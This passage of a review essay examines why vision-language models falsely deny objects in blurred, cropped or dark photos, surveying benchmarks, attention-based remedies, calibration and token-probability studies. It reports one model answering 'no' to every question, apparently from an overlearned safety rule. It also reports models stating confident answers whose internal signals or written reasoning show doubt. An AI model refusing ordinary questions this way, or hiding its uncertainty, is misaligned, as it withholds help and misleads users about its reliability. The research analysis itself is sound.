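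Garg and colleagues took their product photos from this collection. Among the photos that most raters could describe, they selected 729 without defects and 1,130 in which at least four of the five raters had reported the same problem. They then labeled each product's type, brand and variety, and had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B describe every photo. Four researchers checked all 7,436 descriptions by hand. The table shows the share that were correct.

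| Photos | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defects | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
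| All photos with defects | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

In a statistical analysis of all four models, blur reduced the odds of a correct description the most, by 88%, compared with 84% for bad framing and 80% for rotation. For GPT-4.1 alone, blur reduced the odds from about 61:1 to less than 4:1. But rotation hurt Molmo most, and framing was slightly worse than blur for Gemini. Of the photos with defects, 59% had more than one. The 86 blind and low-vision people surveyed for the study rated framing, blur and distance from the object as the problems that most affect an AI's descriptions.

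The scoring was strict. "Tide laundry detergent" counted as wrong if the package contained Tide Pods, so a description marked wrong doesn't mean the model missed the object. The study also had too few dark, overexposed or obstructed photos to analyze, so it didn't measure the effects of the defects that most often kept human raters from identifying objects.

Garg and colleagues also did not ask yes/no questions, so their results do not measure how often models falsely deny that an object is present. But some of the errors could easily lead to false denials. Gemini described a blurred can of kidney beans as sliced strawberries in syrup. If someone had asked it whether the can contained kidney beans, it would probably have said no.

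### At the edge of the frame and beyond it

Small changes at the edge of a photo can determine whether a model recognizes an object. Garg and colleagues describe two photos of the same box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, both blurred and rotated 90 degrees. All four models failed to identify the box in the photo that cuts off half of the "M", but three of the four succeeded when the whole "M" was in view.

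When the visible part of a package could belong to several products, models may name the wrong one. Shown part of a carton of Sprite Zero with the word "zero" in view, three models answered Pepsi and one answered Dr Pepper, though the researchers could still tell it was Sprite.

An object outside the frame is a different case. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, express the difference in a formula for the chance that a model captures an object:

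P(captured) = 1[object in view] × φ.

The first factor is 1 if the object is inside the view and 0 if it is not. The second, φ, is the chance that the view contains enough detail to make the object out. Liu and colleagues apply this to crops of a large image, but a photo of a table can be treated the same way, as a crop of the room. If φ is 0.3 for keys at the blurred left edge, the model has a 30% chance of capturing them. If the keys lie just beyond that edge, the chance is zero. Looking more closely at the image can raise φ, but only another photo can bring the keys into view.

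Suppose a user asks whether her keys are on a table, and the keys are at the blurred edge of one photo and just outside the frame of another. If the model fails to capture the blurred keys, it has no usable information about them from either photo and may say "The keys are not in the picture" both times. That answer is false for the first photo and true for the second, so a POPE-style test would mark only the second correct. But the user asked about the table, and she may leave to search another room after either answer.

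Photos often leave out what is needed to answer a question. In the VizWiz data, 28.7% of the questions about photos were unanswerable, and about 70% of those, or about one question in five overall, came with a photo whose content people could recognize. Chiu and colleagues attribute such cases to the needed content being missing from the view. The photo may show that something is missing, for example when a tabletop runs off the left side. An assistant asked about keys could use this clue to say that it sees none but that the photo shows only part of the table.

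## Why weak evidence turns into "no"

A model with only weak evidence of an object still has to start its answer with some word. That word depends on the pixels, how common the object is in that kind of scene, and how the user phrased the question. Equally weak evidence can therefore lead to "yes" for one object and "no" for another.

### The same trace, two answers

The odds that an object is present are the chance that it is there divided by the chance that it is not. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is zero at an even chance, positive when presence is likelier and negative when absence is. In this form the influences add up:

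log-odds of presence = log-odds from the scene and the wording + evidence from the pixels.

The first term on the right is the prior, which measures how likely the object is to be there before anyone looks at the spot. The second is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of such pixels if the object is there divided by their probability if it is not.

*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an office photo in which GPT-5 found the computer mouse but missed a prominent train. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that 80% of office photos contain a mouse and 1% contain a train of some kind. Suppose also that the model extracts the same faint evidence for both, and that the pixels are twice as likely if the object is there as if it is not.

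| | Mouse | Train |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds from the scene | +1.39 | −4.60 |
| Evidence from the pixels | +0.69 | +0.69 |
| Total | +2.08 | −3.90 |
| Chance that the object is present | 89% | 2% |
| Likelier answer | "Yes" | "No" |

The pixels would have to be 99 times as likely with a train as without one to raise the chance of a train to 50%. A clear view can easily supply that much evidence, so the prior matters most when the view is poor. The wording of the question affects the prior. In the DO-Bench tests, for example, models denied more objects when the question began with a false statement that the object was missing.

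With these numbers, "no" is the better guess about the train. But a user who asks about keys on a table usually has some reason to think they are there, so a model that relies on how often keys appear in photos of tables starts with too low a probability.

Researchers can measure the total for a given model, because the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" is the log-odds of its answer, but they can't tell from this total how much comes from the prior and how much from the pixel evidence. The equation describes how answers change with the scene and the view. It doesn't imply that the network stores the two parts separately and then adds them. Encoders mix information across patches, so the vectors for the train may already reflect the office around it.

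### Objects that do not fit their surroundings

ORIC tests how models answer when the scene suggests the wrong answer about whether an object is there. In a pilot study, Li and colleagues changed only the object in 50 POPE questions, keeping the photos and the correct answers the same. In a photo of a baseball field, for instance, they asked about a vehicle instead of a bat. The accuracy of four models, including GPT-5, fell from 96–100% to 56–60%, where guessing would give 50%.

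The full test has 1,000 questions about present objects and 1,000 about absent ones, all on COCO photographs. To find present objects that don't fit the scene, Li and colleagues ranked the kinds of object in each photo by area and gave GPT-5 the names of the larger half, without the picture. GPT-5 then predicted whether each of the smaller ones would be there, and the test uses those it predicted would be absent. To pick absent objects that would suit each photo, they looked up the most similar other photo and used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image.

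They asked 18 vision-language models each question in four wordings and averaged the results. The table shows eight of the models, with their yes-rates on POPE for comparison.

| Model | Present objects denied | Absent objects reported | Yes-rate on POPE | Yes-rate on ORIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% | 15% | 48% | 45% |
| InternVL3-9B | 28% | 18% | 48% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 29% | 13% | 45% | 42% |
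| Kimi-VL-A3B | 43% | 12% | 41% | 34% |
| Emu3-Chat | 51% | 18% | 43% | 33% |
| GLM-4v-9B | 62% | 8% | 37% | 23% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 18% | 31% | 51% | 56% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 7% | 46% | 61% | 69% |

GPT-5's 13% follows from its accuracy and yes-rate, which don't match the 11% implied by another figure in the paper.

On POPE, 11 of the 18 models said "no" more often than "yes", and the other seven favored "yes". Ten of the 11 favored "no" more strongly on ORIC, and six of the seven favored "yes" more strongly. The remaining two models were already giving the same answer to almost every question. The log-odds account predicts this pattern if each model also has a constant tilt toward one answer, because a fixed tilt decides more cases when the evidence is weak.

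Not all of these denials come from the odd setting. When Li and colleagues chose the objects at random, GPT-5 still missed 18% of those present, compared with 28% when they chose present objects that didn't fit. That selection also produces more small objects, which make up about 45% of ORIC's present objects and 28% of POPE's. But GPT-5's recall was lower on ORIC than on POPE in every size class, at 68% against 78% for small objects, 72% against 88% for medium ones and 84% against 94% for large ones. If POPE's objects had ORIC's mix of sizes, GPT-5's recall would fall by only about 3 points, leaving a gap of about 13. Some of that gap may still reflect visual difficulty, since objects that don't fit may more often be partly hidden or in the background. GPT-5 also selected the present objects, picking ones it predicted would be absent, which may make the test harder for GPT-5 than for other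 models.

Removing an object from a photo and leaving everything else also shows the influence of the scene. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing without Looking*, using POPE photos and seven open models. With the object in view, the models answered "yes" 93% to 99% of the time. When the researchers blacked out the object's exact shape, the range fell to 67% to 94%. The black shape still shows the object's outline, but even when they covered the whole rectangle around the object, the models said "yes" 44% to 84% of the time. They also measured the log-odds, log p(yes) − log p(no), which fell when the object was hidden but mostly stayed above zero. The rest of the photo was enough to support a "yes" about an object that suited the scene. For an object that doesn't suit the scene, the same influence would make "no" more likely.

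### Does low confidence cause omissions?

*ORIC* attributes both denial and fabrication to a conflict between weak visual evidence and strong expectations from the scene. Si and colleagues argue that the two errors have different causes. They argue that a model omits or denies an object when it has picked up the right visual features but maps them to words with too little confidence, and fabricates an object when it has learned a false association in training. For example, a model that has seen many bathrooms with both a toilet and a sink may take part of a toilet as evidence of a sink.

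Their main evidence for the first claim comes from the photo in which the model said there was no spoon. Some of the model's attention heads, which control which parts of the input it draws on, focused on the place where the spoon was. The researchers conclude that the model had captured the spoon's features and failed later. But attention only shows where a model took information from, and that information may not have been good enough to distinguish a spoon from a pen.

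Si and colleagues then divided each image into patches that received high attention and patches that received low attention, and artificially changed the attention to each group. Strengthening attention to the high-attention patches made the model answer "yes" more often, and strengthening attention to the low-attention patches made it answer "no" more often. In their interpretation, the low-attention patches act as evidence of absence because the model can't connect them to the object and defaults to "no". However, both effects occurred whether or not the object was in the picture. An intervention that improved perception should produce more "yes" answers when the object is present and more "no" answers when it is absent. Shifting the answers in the same direction in both cases looks more like a change in the constant tilt.

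Their remedy, Visual Potential Field Calibration (VPFC), tries to get around this without knowing the right answer. It relies on a pattern they observed: high-attention patches tend to form a cluster when the object is present and to scatter when it is absent. The method has four steps:

1. Take the 25% of patches with the most attention and find their center.
2. Strengthen attention slightly, by a factor of 0.05, in a square of the same total area around that center.
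3. Record how this changes the model's internal values, h.
4. Add four times that change, Δ, to the original values in the most important quarter of the attention heads, so that h becomes h + 4Δ.

The square favors "yes" if the patches form a cluster, because it covers them, but favors "no" if they are scattered, because it also includes low-attention patches. The method could fail if there were keys at both ends of a table, because the center would fall on the bare wood between them.

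VPFC raised accuracy on POPE by 2 to 3 percentage points for both models tested. Si and colleagues give accuracy and F1 in their main results, from which the two error rates follow:

| Model and split | Present objects denied, before → after | Absent objects reported, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 24% → 18% | 2% → 2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, popular | 24% → 17% | 6% → 8% |
| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | 24% → 22% | 9% → 6% |
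| Qwen-VL, random | 20% → 16% | 6% → 4% |
| Qwen-VL, popular | 20% → 19% | 11% → 5% |
| Qwen-VL, adversarial | 22% → 22% | 13% → 9% |

For LLaVA-1.5, the results broadly support the claim that VPFC reduces denials without adding fabrications. For Qwen-VL, most of the gain on the popular and adversarial splits came from fewer fabrications, and denials hardly changed. The three splits share their questions about present objects, so the denial rates with VPFC should be the same on all three. For LLaVA-1.5 they range from 17% to 22%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

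VPFC did better than visual contrastive decoding, an older method that compares a model's scores for the original image with its scores for a distorted copy. On the adversarial split, the older method lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.6% to 79.3%, mostly because the model fabricated more objects. Both models tested date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about whether newer models deny objects for the same reason.

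### Did the encoder miss it, or did the language model ignore it?

If the encoder captured the keys, the language model could avoid the denial by making better use of the encoder's output, but it cannot recover keys that the encoder missed. Researchers could test which happened by training a simple classifier on the encoder's vectors and checking whether it finds the objects that the full model denies. An attention map like the one for the spoon is weaker evidence of what the encoder captured.

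Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Blind but Silenced*, argue that the visual information remains in the model but patterns learned from text suppress it. They focus on attention sinks, which are image patches, often in the background, that receive a lot of attention although they show nothing relevant. Other researchers treat these patches as noise, but Xiao and colleagues think the model uses them to store visual information that it hasn't put into words.

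To test this, they compared normal photos with a plain-colored image. The sinks appeared in both. They then looked at which words the model's intermediate layers favored. The word rankings stayed stable from layer to layer for the plain image but fluctuated for normal photos. This suggests that a photo's content affects the middle layers, but it doesn't show that those layers represented a particular object that the model later denied.

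Their remedy, called ACE, pastes two out-of-place objects, such as a polar bear, into the background of the photo and checks what changes. It then adjusts the model's scores for each possible next word:

final score = original score − λ × score with the pasted objects + β × score from stable visual features.

The penalty λ grows when pasting in the objects barely changes the model's predictions. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is relying on habit, but a correct "yes" about a spoon also shouldn't change when a polar bear is pasted elsewhere in the picture.

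On POPE's adversarial split, ACE raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 80.1% to 84.7% and its F1 from 81.0% to 82.6%. Xiao and colleagues conclude from the F1 scores that the method doesn't simply produce more "no" answers. But the same figures imply that the share of present objects denied rose from 16% to 27%, while the share of absent objects reported fell from 24% to 4%, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 54% to 38%. If ACE had released suppressed information about visible objects, the model should have denied fewer of them. For another model, LLaVA-NeXT, the error rates can't be calculated because the published accuracy and F1 on this split are inconsistent if half the objects are present.

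Lan and colleagues offer some evidence that the encoder itself loses detail. They divided the image into a grid of 16 blocks and compared the vectors from different blocks at each layer of an encoder. In the early layers, the vectors were clearly different. By layer 23, they nearly all pointed in the same direction, which could make it harder to tell what is where. But vectors can be very similar overall and still differ in the small ways that identify an object, and the researchers didn't separate objects the model reported from objects it denied.

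Their other results suggest that much of the information does get through. Deleting 75% of the image vectors after the encoder lowered the POPE accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-4B by only about 3 points, so information about the objects in those photos must be spread over many vectors. Information about keys that fill only one or two patches may be easier to lose.

In another test, Lan and colleagues asked a model to name the objects in a photo and checked where the visible object ranked among all possible next words. Its median rank was 85th, which they take to mean that the model represents the object only weakly. But when they replaced the object with something else, the original object's median rank dropped to 458th, so the model had registered it to some extent. Evidence this weak might be enough for the model to answer "yes" in a scene where the object is common, but not where it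 is rare.

Both kinds of failure probably occur. Sometimes an object shrinks to a gray speck before it reaches the encoder, and its detail is lost. In other cases the image contains enough detail but the model fails to use it. For example, cutting photos into tiles improved Claude's answers even though the service hadn't shrunk the original photos. These studies don't establish how many false denials each kind of failure causes.

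### Do models prefer the word "no"?

A model could also say "no" for a reason that has nothing to do with images. Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) gave text-only models reasoning problems rewritten as yes/no questions in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*. The models were usually right when they said "yes", but they said "no" to many questions whose answer was "yes". In the examples the researchers plotted, the models also gave their "no" answers higher probabilities than their "yes" answers. Yu and colleagues traced part of this bias to attention heads that focus on the word "No" in the instructions, whatever the question is about. Of the 100 heads with the strongest effect, 74% to 80% were the same across different subjects.

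Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, asked whether models favor the meaning of a negative answer or just the word. They put the same questions in two formats, one answered with "yes" or "no" and one with a choice between two statements. For each format they subtracted the accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" from the accuracy on those whose answer is "no". Their bias score is half the difference between the two formats:

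bias = ½ × (Δ for yes/no questions − Δ for multiple choice).

Suppose a model gets 90% of the "no" cases and 60% of the "yes" cases right in the yes/no format, but 80% and 70% in multiple choice. Then Δ is 0.3 in the first format and 0.1 in the second, and the bias score is 0.1. Song and colleagues found that the bias toward "no" was consistently weaker in multiple choice, which suggests that much of it came from the word "no" itself. The bias was strongest when the model lacked the knowledge to answer. Supplying relevant text or an "I don't know" option generally reduced it, while asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to increase it.

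A blurred photo resembles a question the model doesn't know the answer to, so the same habit could produce false denials. But results with images are mixed. Seven of the 18 models in ORIC favored "yes", as did most of the early models tested on POPE. When Lan and colleagues removed the image, the models' log-odds showed little preference for either answer. A strong general preference for "no" should have appeared in that test.

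Step-by-step reasoning also did not have the effect that Song and colleagues found in text. In the ORIC tests, it left Qwen3-VL-8B's denials at 25% and raised its fabrications from 15% to 18%. An "unknown" option made little difference to most of the models that Lan and colleagues tested. Two of the models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B, chose it for about 80% of heavily distorted images but never when there was no image.

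A model's lean toward "yes" or "no" can vary between tests. The published scores for LLaVA-1.5 on the adversarial split imply a yes-rate of 43% in Si and colleagues' tests and 54% in Xiao and colleagues' tests, before either team applied its remedy. Differences in the prompt or the scoring could explain the gap. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered "no" to every question on both POPE and ORIC. Li and colleagues blame an overlearned safety rule about identifying people. If they are right, the model's answers had little to do with what was in the photos.

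Some vision-language models clearly favor "no", but the text-only results don't show why. Researchers could test whether the word itself is responsible by repeating Song and colleagues' comparison with photos. They could ask a model whether there are keys on the table, then have it choose between "the table has keys on it" and "the table has no keys on it".

### When fighting fabrication adds denials

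Some methods that reduce fabrication also increase denials, as the POPE results showed. Log-odds help to separate a real gain in recognition from a mere shift toward "no". Let r be recall, f the share of absent objects that the model reports, and L(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). Then

separation = L(r) − L(f), and lean = ½ × (L(r) + L(f)).

Separation measures how well the model distinguishes present objects from absent ones. Lean is positive if the model favors "yes" and negative if it favors "no". The table shows the values these formulas give for the ORIC, VPFC and ACE results. The first row is for Qwen3-VL-8B on ORIC, and the others are for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE's adversarial split.

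| Method | Present objects denied | Absent objects reported | Separation | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ORIC questions | 25% → 24% | 15% → 10% | 2.8 → 3.3 | −0.3 → −0.5 |
| VPFC | 24% → 22% | 9% → 6% | 3.5 → 3.9 | −0.6 → −0.7 |
| ACE, penalty only | 16% → 26% | 24% → 10% | 2.8 → 3.2 | +0.3 → −0.6 |
| ACE, complete | 16% → 27% | 24% → 4% | 2.8 → 4.3 | +0.3 → −1.2 |

All four improved separation and moved the model toward "no". With ACE, the shift was large enough to add many denials. Xiao and colleagues call the penalty-only version over-conservative, and they added the reward for stable visual features to correct this. The reward improved separation further but didn't reduce the denials.

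Only the first row involves training. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions, rewarding correct answers. Half the questions were about objects that were present but didn't fit their scenes. Fabrications fell by a third, but denials hardly changed. So training can reduce fabrication without increasing denials, at least when half the examples reward the model for finding what is there. It may not reduce denials either, since even after training on out-of-place objects, the model still denied almost a quarter of them.

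## Why the denial sounds certain

When an assistant answers "No, there are no keys on the table", three things could indicate how doubtful that "no" is: its token probability, the confidence the model states when asked, and the wording of the answer. These can indicate different levels of doubt, and the user normally gets only the wording. Models seldom express doubt in the wording unless told to.

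### Confidence stated on request

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, asked models to end each answer with a confidence between 0% and 100%. The questions covered academic subjects (MMMU-Pro), videos, facts about what an image shows (Visual SimpleQA) and mathematics with diagrams (MathVision and MathVista). To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten bins by stated confidence and computed

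calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

Zero is perfect. The table shows some of the models.

| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro calibration error | Visual SimpleQA calibration error | MathVision accuracy | MathVision calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 0.085 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 0.069 | 52.4% | 0.327 |
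| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 0.145 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 0.275 | 43.0% | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 0.371 | 40.8% | 0.580 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | 38.7% | 0.492 | 0.421 | 28.3% | 0.612 |

Most of the models were overconfident. GPT-4.1 answered 43% of the MathVision questions correctly, and its calibration error implies that its average stated confidence was above 95%.

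The two best-calibrated models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, can work with the image during their reasoning, while o1 reasons only in text. On MMMU-Pro, o3 was only slightly more accurate than o1 but had a fifth of its calibration error, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. Xuan and colleagues credit the visual reasoning. But OpenAI hasn't published how it trained either of the two models, so something else in their training could be responsible.

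Models were also worse at judging their answers about pictures than about text. When Xuan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B the same mathematics problems as text and as images, its calibration error was 0.008 for text and 0.353 for images. The text versions were easy, so high confidence was usually justified. With images, the model made more mistakes but often remained just as confident. When the researchers asked it to describe the image and rate its confidence in the description before answering, its calibration error across all subjects fell from 0.431 to 0.365.

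None of these tasks involves judging whether an object is in a photo, so the results don't show how confident models are when they make false denials. For the opposite error, Erol cites a study by Zhao and colleagues in which models stated nearly 100% confidence in objects they had fabricated.

Poor image quality makes stated confidence less reliable. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested three commercial models on damaged images and found that the models became worse at estimating their own uncertainty as the damage increased.

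### Token probabilities and damaged photos

Companies often don't let outsiders read their models' token probabilities, but anyone can read those of an open model. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two open models with about 2 billion parameters each, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. Each model picked the name of the dish in 100 food photos from four options. Ferdous then repeated the test with the photos artificially damaged in six ways, each at three levels of severity, which gave 3,800 answers in all.

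Ferdous averaged the token probabilities within each answer. If the answer is just "No", this average is the probability of the token "No".

The main measure was AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 means confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than random guessing. The table shows results for Qwen2-VL.

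| Photos | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe loss of resolution | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate low light | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

In the first four rows, token probability was much better at identifying the wrong answers. Each row rests on only 7 to 13 errors, so the individual figures are uncertain, but token probability did better in all four. SmolVLM's token probabilities were less informative, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.96. It also rarely stated a confidence, and only one of five attempts in a pilot test produced a usable number.

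Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% whatever Ferdous did to the photos. A constant like this can look well calibrated. As *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the usual calibration error doesn't measure whether a signal can sort right answers from wrong ones. An older measure, the Brier score, takes both into account. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong), and it breaks down into

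Brier score = miscalibration − sorting power + unpredictability of the task.

Suppose an assistant states 90% confidence in every "no" and is right nine times out of ten. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but because it is the same for every denial, it doesn't help a user tell which ones are more likely to be wrong.

### When both signals fail

Ferdous simulated severe low light by reducing the photos' brightness to 15% and adding noise. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% on undamaged photos to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Its stated confidence fell by only 3 percentage points and its average token probability by 6. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, and its token probabilities no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

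An app could ask for a new photo whenever the token probability of its answer falls below some threshold. This might catch many of the errors caused by glare or blur. In a very dark kitchen, though, the app would probably still answer, because the probabilities are nearly as high as in good light.

The denial may sound certain because the model computes its answer and its doubt from the same vectors. To give "No" a suitably low probability, the model needs some sign that it could easily have missed the keys. If darkness has left neither the keys nor a recognizable sign of missing information in the vectors, they resemble the vectors for a photo of an empty table.

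Adjusting the confidence afterward doesn't solve this. Ferdous tried temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's confidence values more or less extreme by the same rule. On good photos, Qwen2-VL's stated confidence was about 90% but it was right 99% of the time, so the correction raised its confidence, and the calibration error fell from 0.090 to 0.002. The correction also raised the model's confidence on the darkest photos, where the error grew from 0.650 to 0.756. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model, a check that doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

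*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), a larger study, compared eight ways of estimating uncertainty in 12 models that answered questions about medical images. The estimates were least reliable where the models were least accurate. When the researchers removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions, accuracy collapsed but the uncertainty estimates barely changed.

Ferdous's results come from small models and multiple-choice questions about food, so they don't show what probabilities a leading assistant assigns when it denies that keys are present. Token probability also isn't always a better signal than stated confidence. In the text conversations studied in *Not One Belief* (2026), stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 after the first answer, against about 0.85 for token probability. After a second turn designed to persuade the model, stated confidence did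 better, at 0.73 against 0.63. So a user who replies "Are you sure? I left them there" might change which signal is more informative.

*Asking Is Not Enough* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that the comparison can also depend on measurement choices, such as which answer string researchers score. For a denial, researchers have to decide which of its possible openings to count.

The reason the two signals separate is not settled. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites Miao and Ungar, who found that language models use unrelated directions of their internal values to represent how likely they are to be right and how much confidence they will state. If vision-language models do the same, a model could have information about its likely error that has little effect on the percentage it states.

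### Asking again and getting the same "no"

Developers who can't read token probabilities can ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers vary. One method, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and computes

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If ten attempts give seven "no" answers and three "yes" answers, H is 0.61, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups. If all ten are "no", H is zero, which indicates no doubt.

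Repeated sampling draws on the same token probabilities each time. If "No" has a probability of 98%, there is about an 82% chance that all ten answers in a set of ten will begin with "No", even if the keys are in the photo.

In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe an ambiguous picture of a bag. The model called it a pouch on every attempt, so the semantic entropy of its answers was low. When they altered the image slightly, the answers included "pouch", "bag" and "pocket".

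They then tested whether this happens more generally, using ambiguous images that Qwen2.5-VL had answered questions about incorrectly. They translated the vector for each part of an image into probabilities over words and measured how widely these were spread. When the spread was wide, repeated sampling produced varied answers, which revealed the model's doubt. When the probabilities were concentrated on particular words, the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Altering the image made these answers vary too.

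Rewording the question also produces varied answers, but the variation may have little to do with the picture. Ta and colleagues combined reworded questions with altered images and grouped the answers by meaning. For Qwen2.5-VL, an average of 54% of the answers in a group came from a single rewording, while 39% came from a single version of the image. Their method therefore changes only the image. It measures how far apart the groups are in meaning, giving more weight to larger groups. It estimated uncertainty more reliably than the alternatives across five models and five sets of questions.

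If the keys are at a blurred edge, testing slightly altered copies of the photo might change the answer from "no" to "yes" and reveal the uncertainty. This can't help if the keys have already disappeared from the image, because every copy would then produce "no", just as copies of a photo of an empty table would.

### Recognizing missing evidence but answering anyway

A model may also register that the evidence is insufficient and answer without mentioning it. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) tested this in *TRAPSBench* with 1,404 pairs of questions about simulated physics videos. In each pair, the video shows the answer to one question, such as how tumbling dice land. The other can't be answered because a wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early, or the question is faulty (for example, it asks about a ball that doesn't exist).

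The models replied in their own words, and three AI judges checked the replies for expressions of uncertainty. Under the standard instructions, which didn't mention declining to answer, most replies to the unanswerable questions expressed no uncertainty. The last column shows the results with instructions to answer "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Declined unanswerable questions, standard instructions | Declined unanswerable questions, told to say "I don't know" |
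|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 70% | 10% | 57% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72% | 18% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 49% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 30% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 70% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 66% | 29% | 74% |

A model could raise the last two columns by declining everything, so Pramono and colleagues combine the results into one score:

score = accuracy × (share of unanswerable questions declined − share of answerable questions declined).

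If the difference is negative, the score is zero. The best of the 16 models scored 0.29 out of a possible 1 under the standard instructions and 0.57 with the added instruction. The models in the table still declined at most 6% of the answerable questions, so the added instruction didn't just make them refuse all kinds of questions more often.

Pramono and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish answerable from unanswerable cases using the internal values of Qwen3-VL-8B, then tested it on a kind of case it had not seen in training. The best AUROC was 0.91, for a classifier trained on videos with a wall and tested on faulty questions about complete videos. Other combinations scored as low as 0.57. The classifier worked almost as well on cases where the model had given an unwarranted answer, so the internal values contained information about answerability that the model's answer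 didn't reflect.

They also changed the model's internal values directly while it was generating an answer. They replaced h with h + αv, where v is the average difference between the values for unanswerable and answerable cases and α is a multiplier. With instructions that allowed "I don't know", this raised the share of answerable questions that Qwen3-VL-8B declined from 11% to 54%. The standard instructions almost completely blocked the effect, and the share rose only from 0% to 1%. This block was weaker in a Gemma model and absent in a LLaVA model.

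A model's written reasoning sometimes expresses doubt that its final answer leaves out. This happened in 24% of the unwarranted answers that Pramono and colleagues examined from Qwen3-VL Thinking. That model declined fewer unanswerable questions than the version without extended reasoning, but Gemini 2.5 Flash declined more with reasoning (49%) than without it (34%).

Predicting where dice will land is different from finding keys, but some of the results are relevant to what kind of missing evidence a model can detect. The direction v transferred well to other cases when it came from videos with a wall, but poorly when it came from videos that stopped too early. Pramono and colleagues suggest that a wall makes the gap obvious, while a shortened video still looks complete. A newspaper covering half the table is like the wall, but when keys appear only as a speck in an otherwise sharp photo,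 nothing obviously looks missing, so the model may have no uncertainty to express.

### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues blame part of the problem on how developers score models, first in the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and then in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they favor models that guess.

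A penalty for errors changes this. Let q be the chance that an answer is right and L the number of points lost for a wrong one. The expected score for answering is

q − L(1 − q),

and for declining it is zero. Answering is better only if q is greater than t = L / (1 + L). Turned around, a tester who wants the model to answer only when it is more than t sure should set the penalty at

L = t / (1 − t).

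For thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the penalties are 1, 3 and 9 points.

In the earlier example with the keys at a blurred edge, a failed search left a 41% chance that the keys were there, so "no" had a 59% chance of being right. With no penalty for a wrong answer, "no" has an expected score of 0.59, while "I can't tell" scores zero. With a penalty of 1, "no" still scores higher, at 0.59 − 0.41 = 0.18. With a penalty of 3, its expected score is 0.59 − 3 × 0.41 = −0.64, so the model should say "I can't tell".

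Kalai and colleagues showed the effect on 4,326 factual questions without images. They had a model answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced accuracy from 71% to 61%. Going by the published scores, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, yet the more cautious version would rank lower on accuracy.

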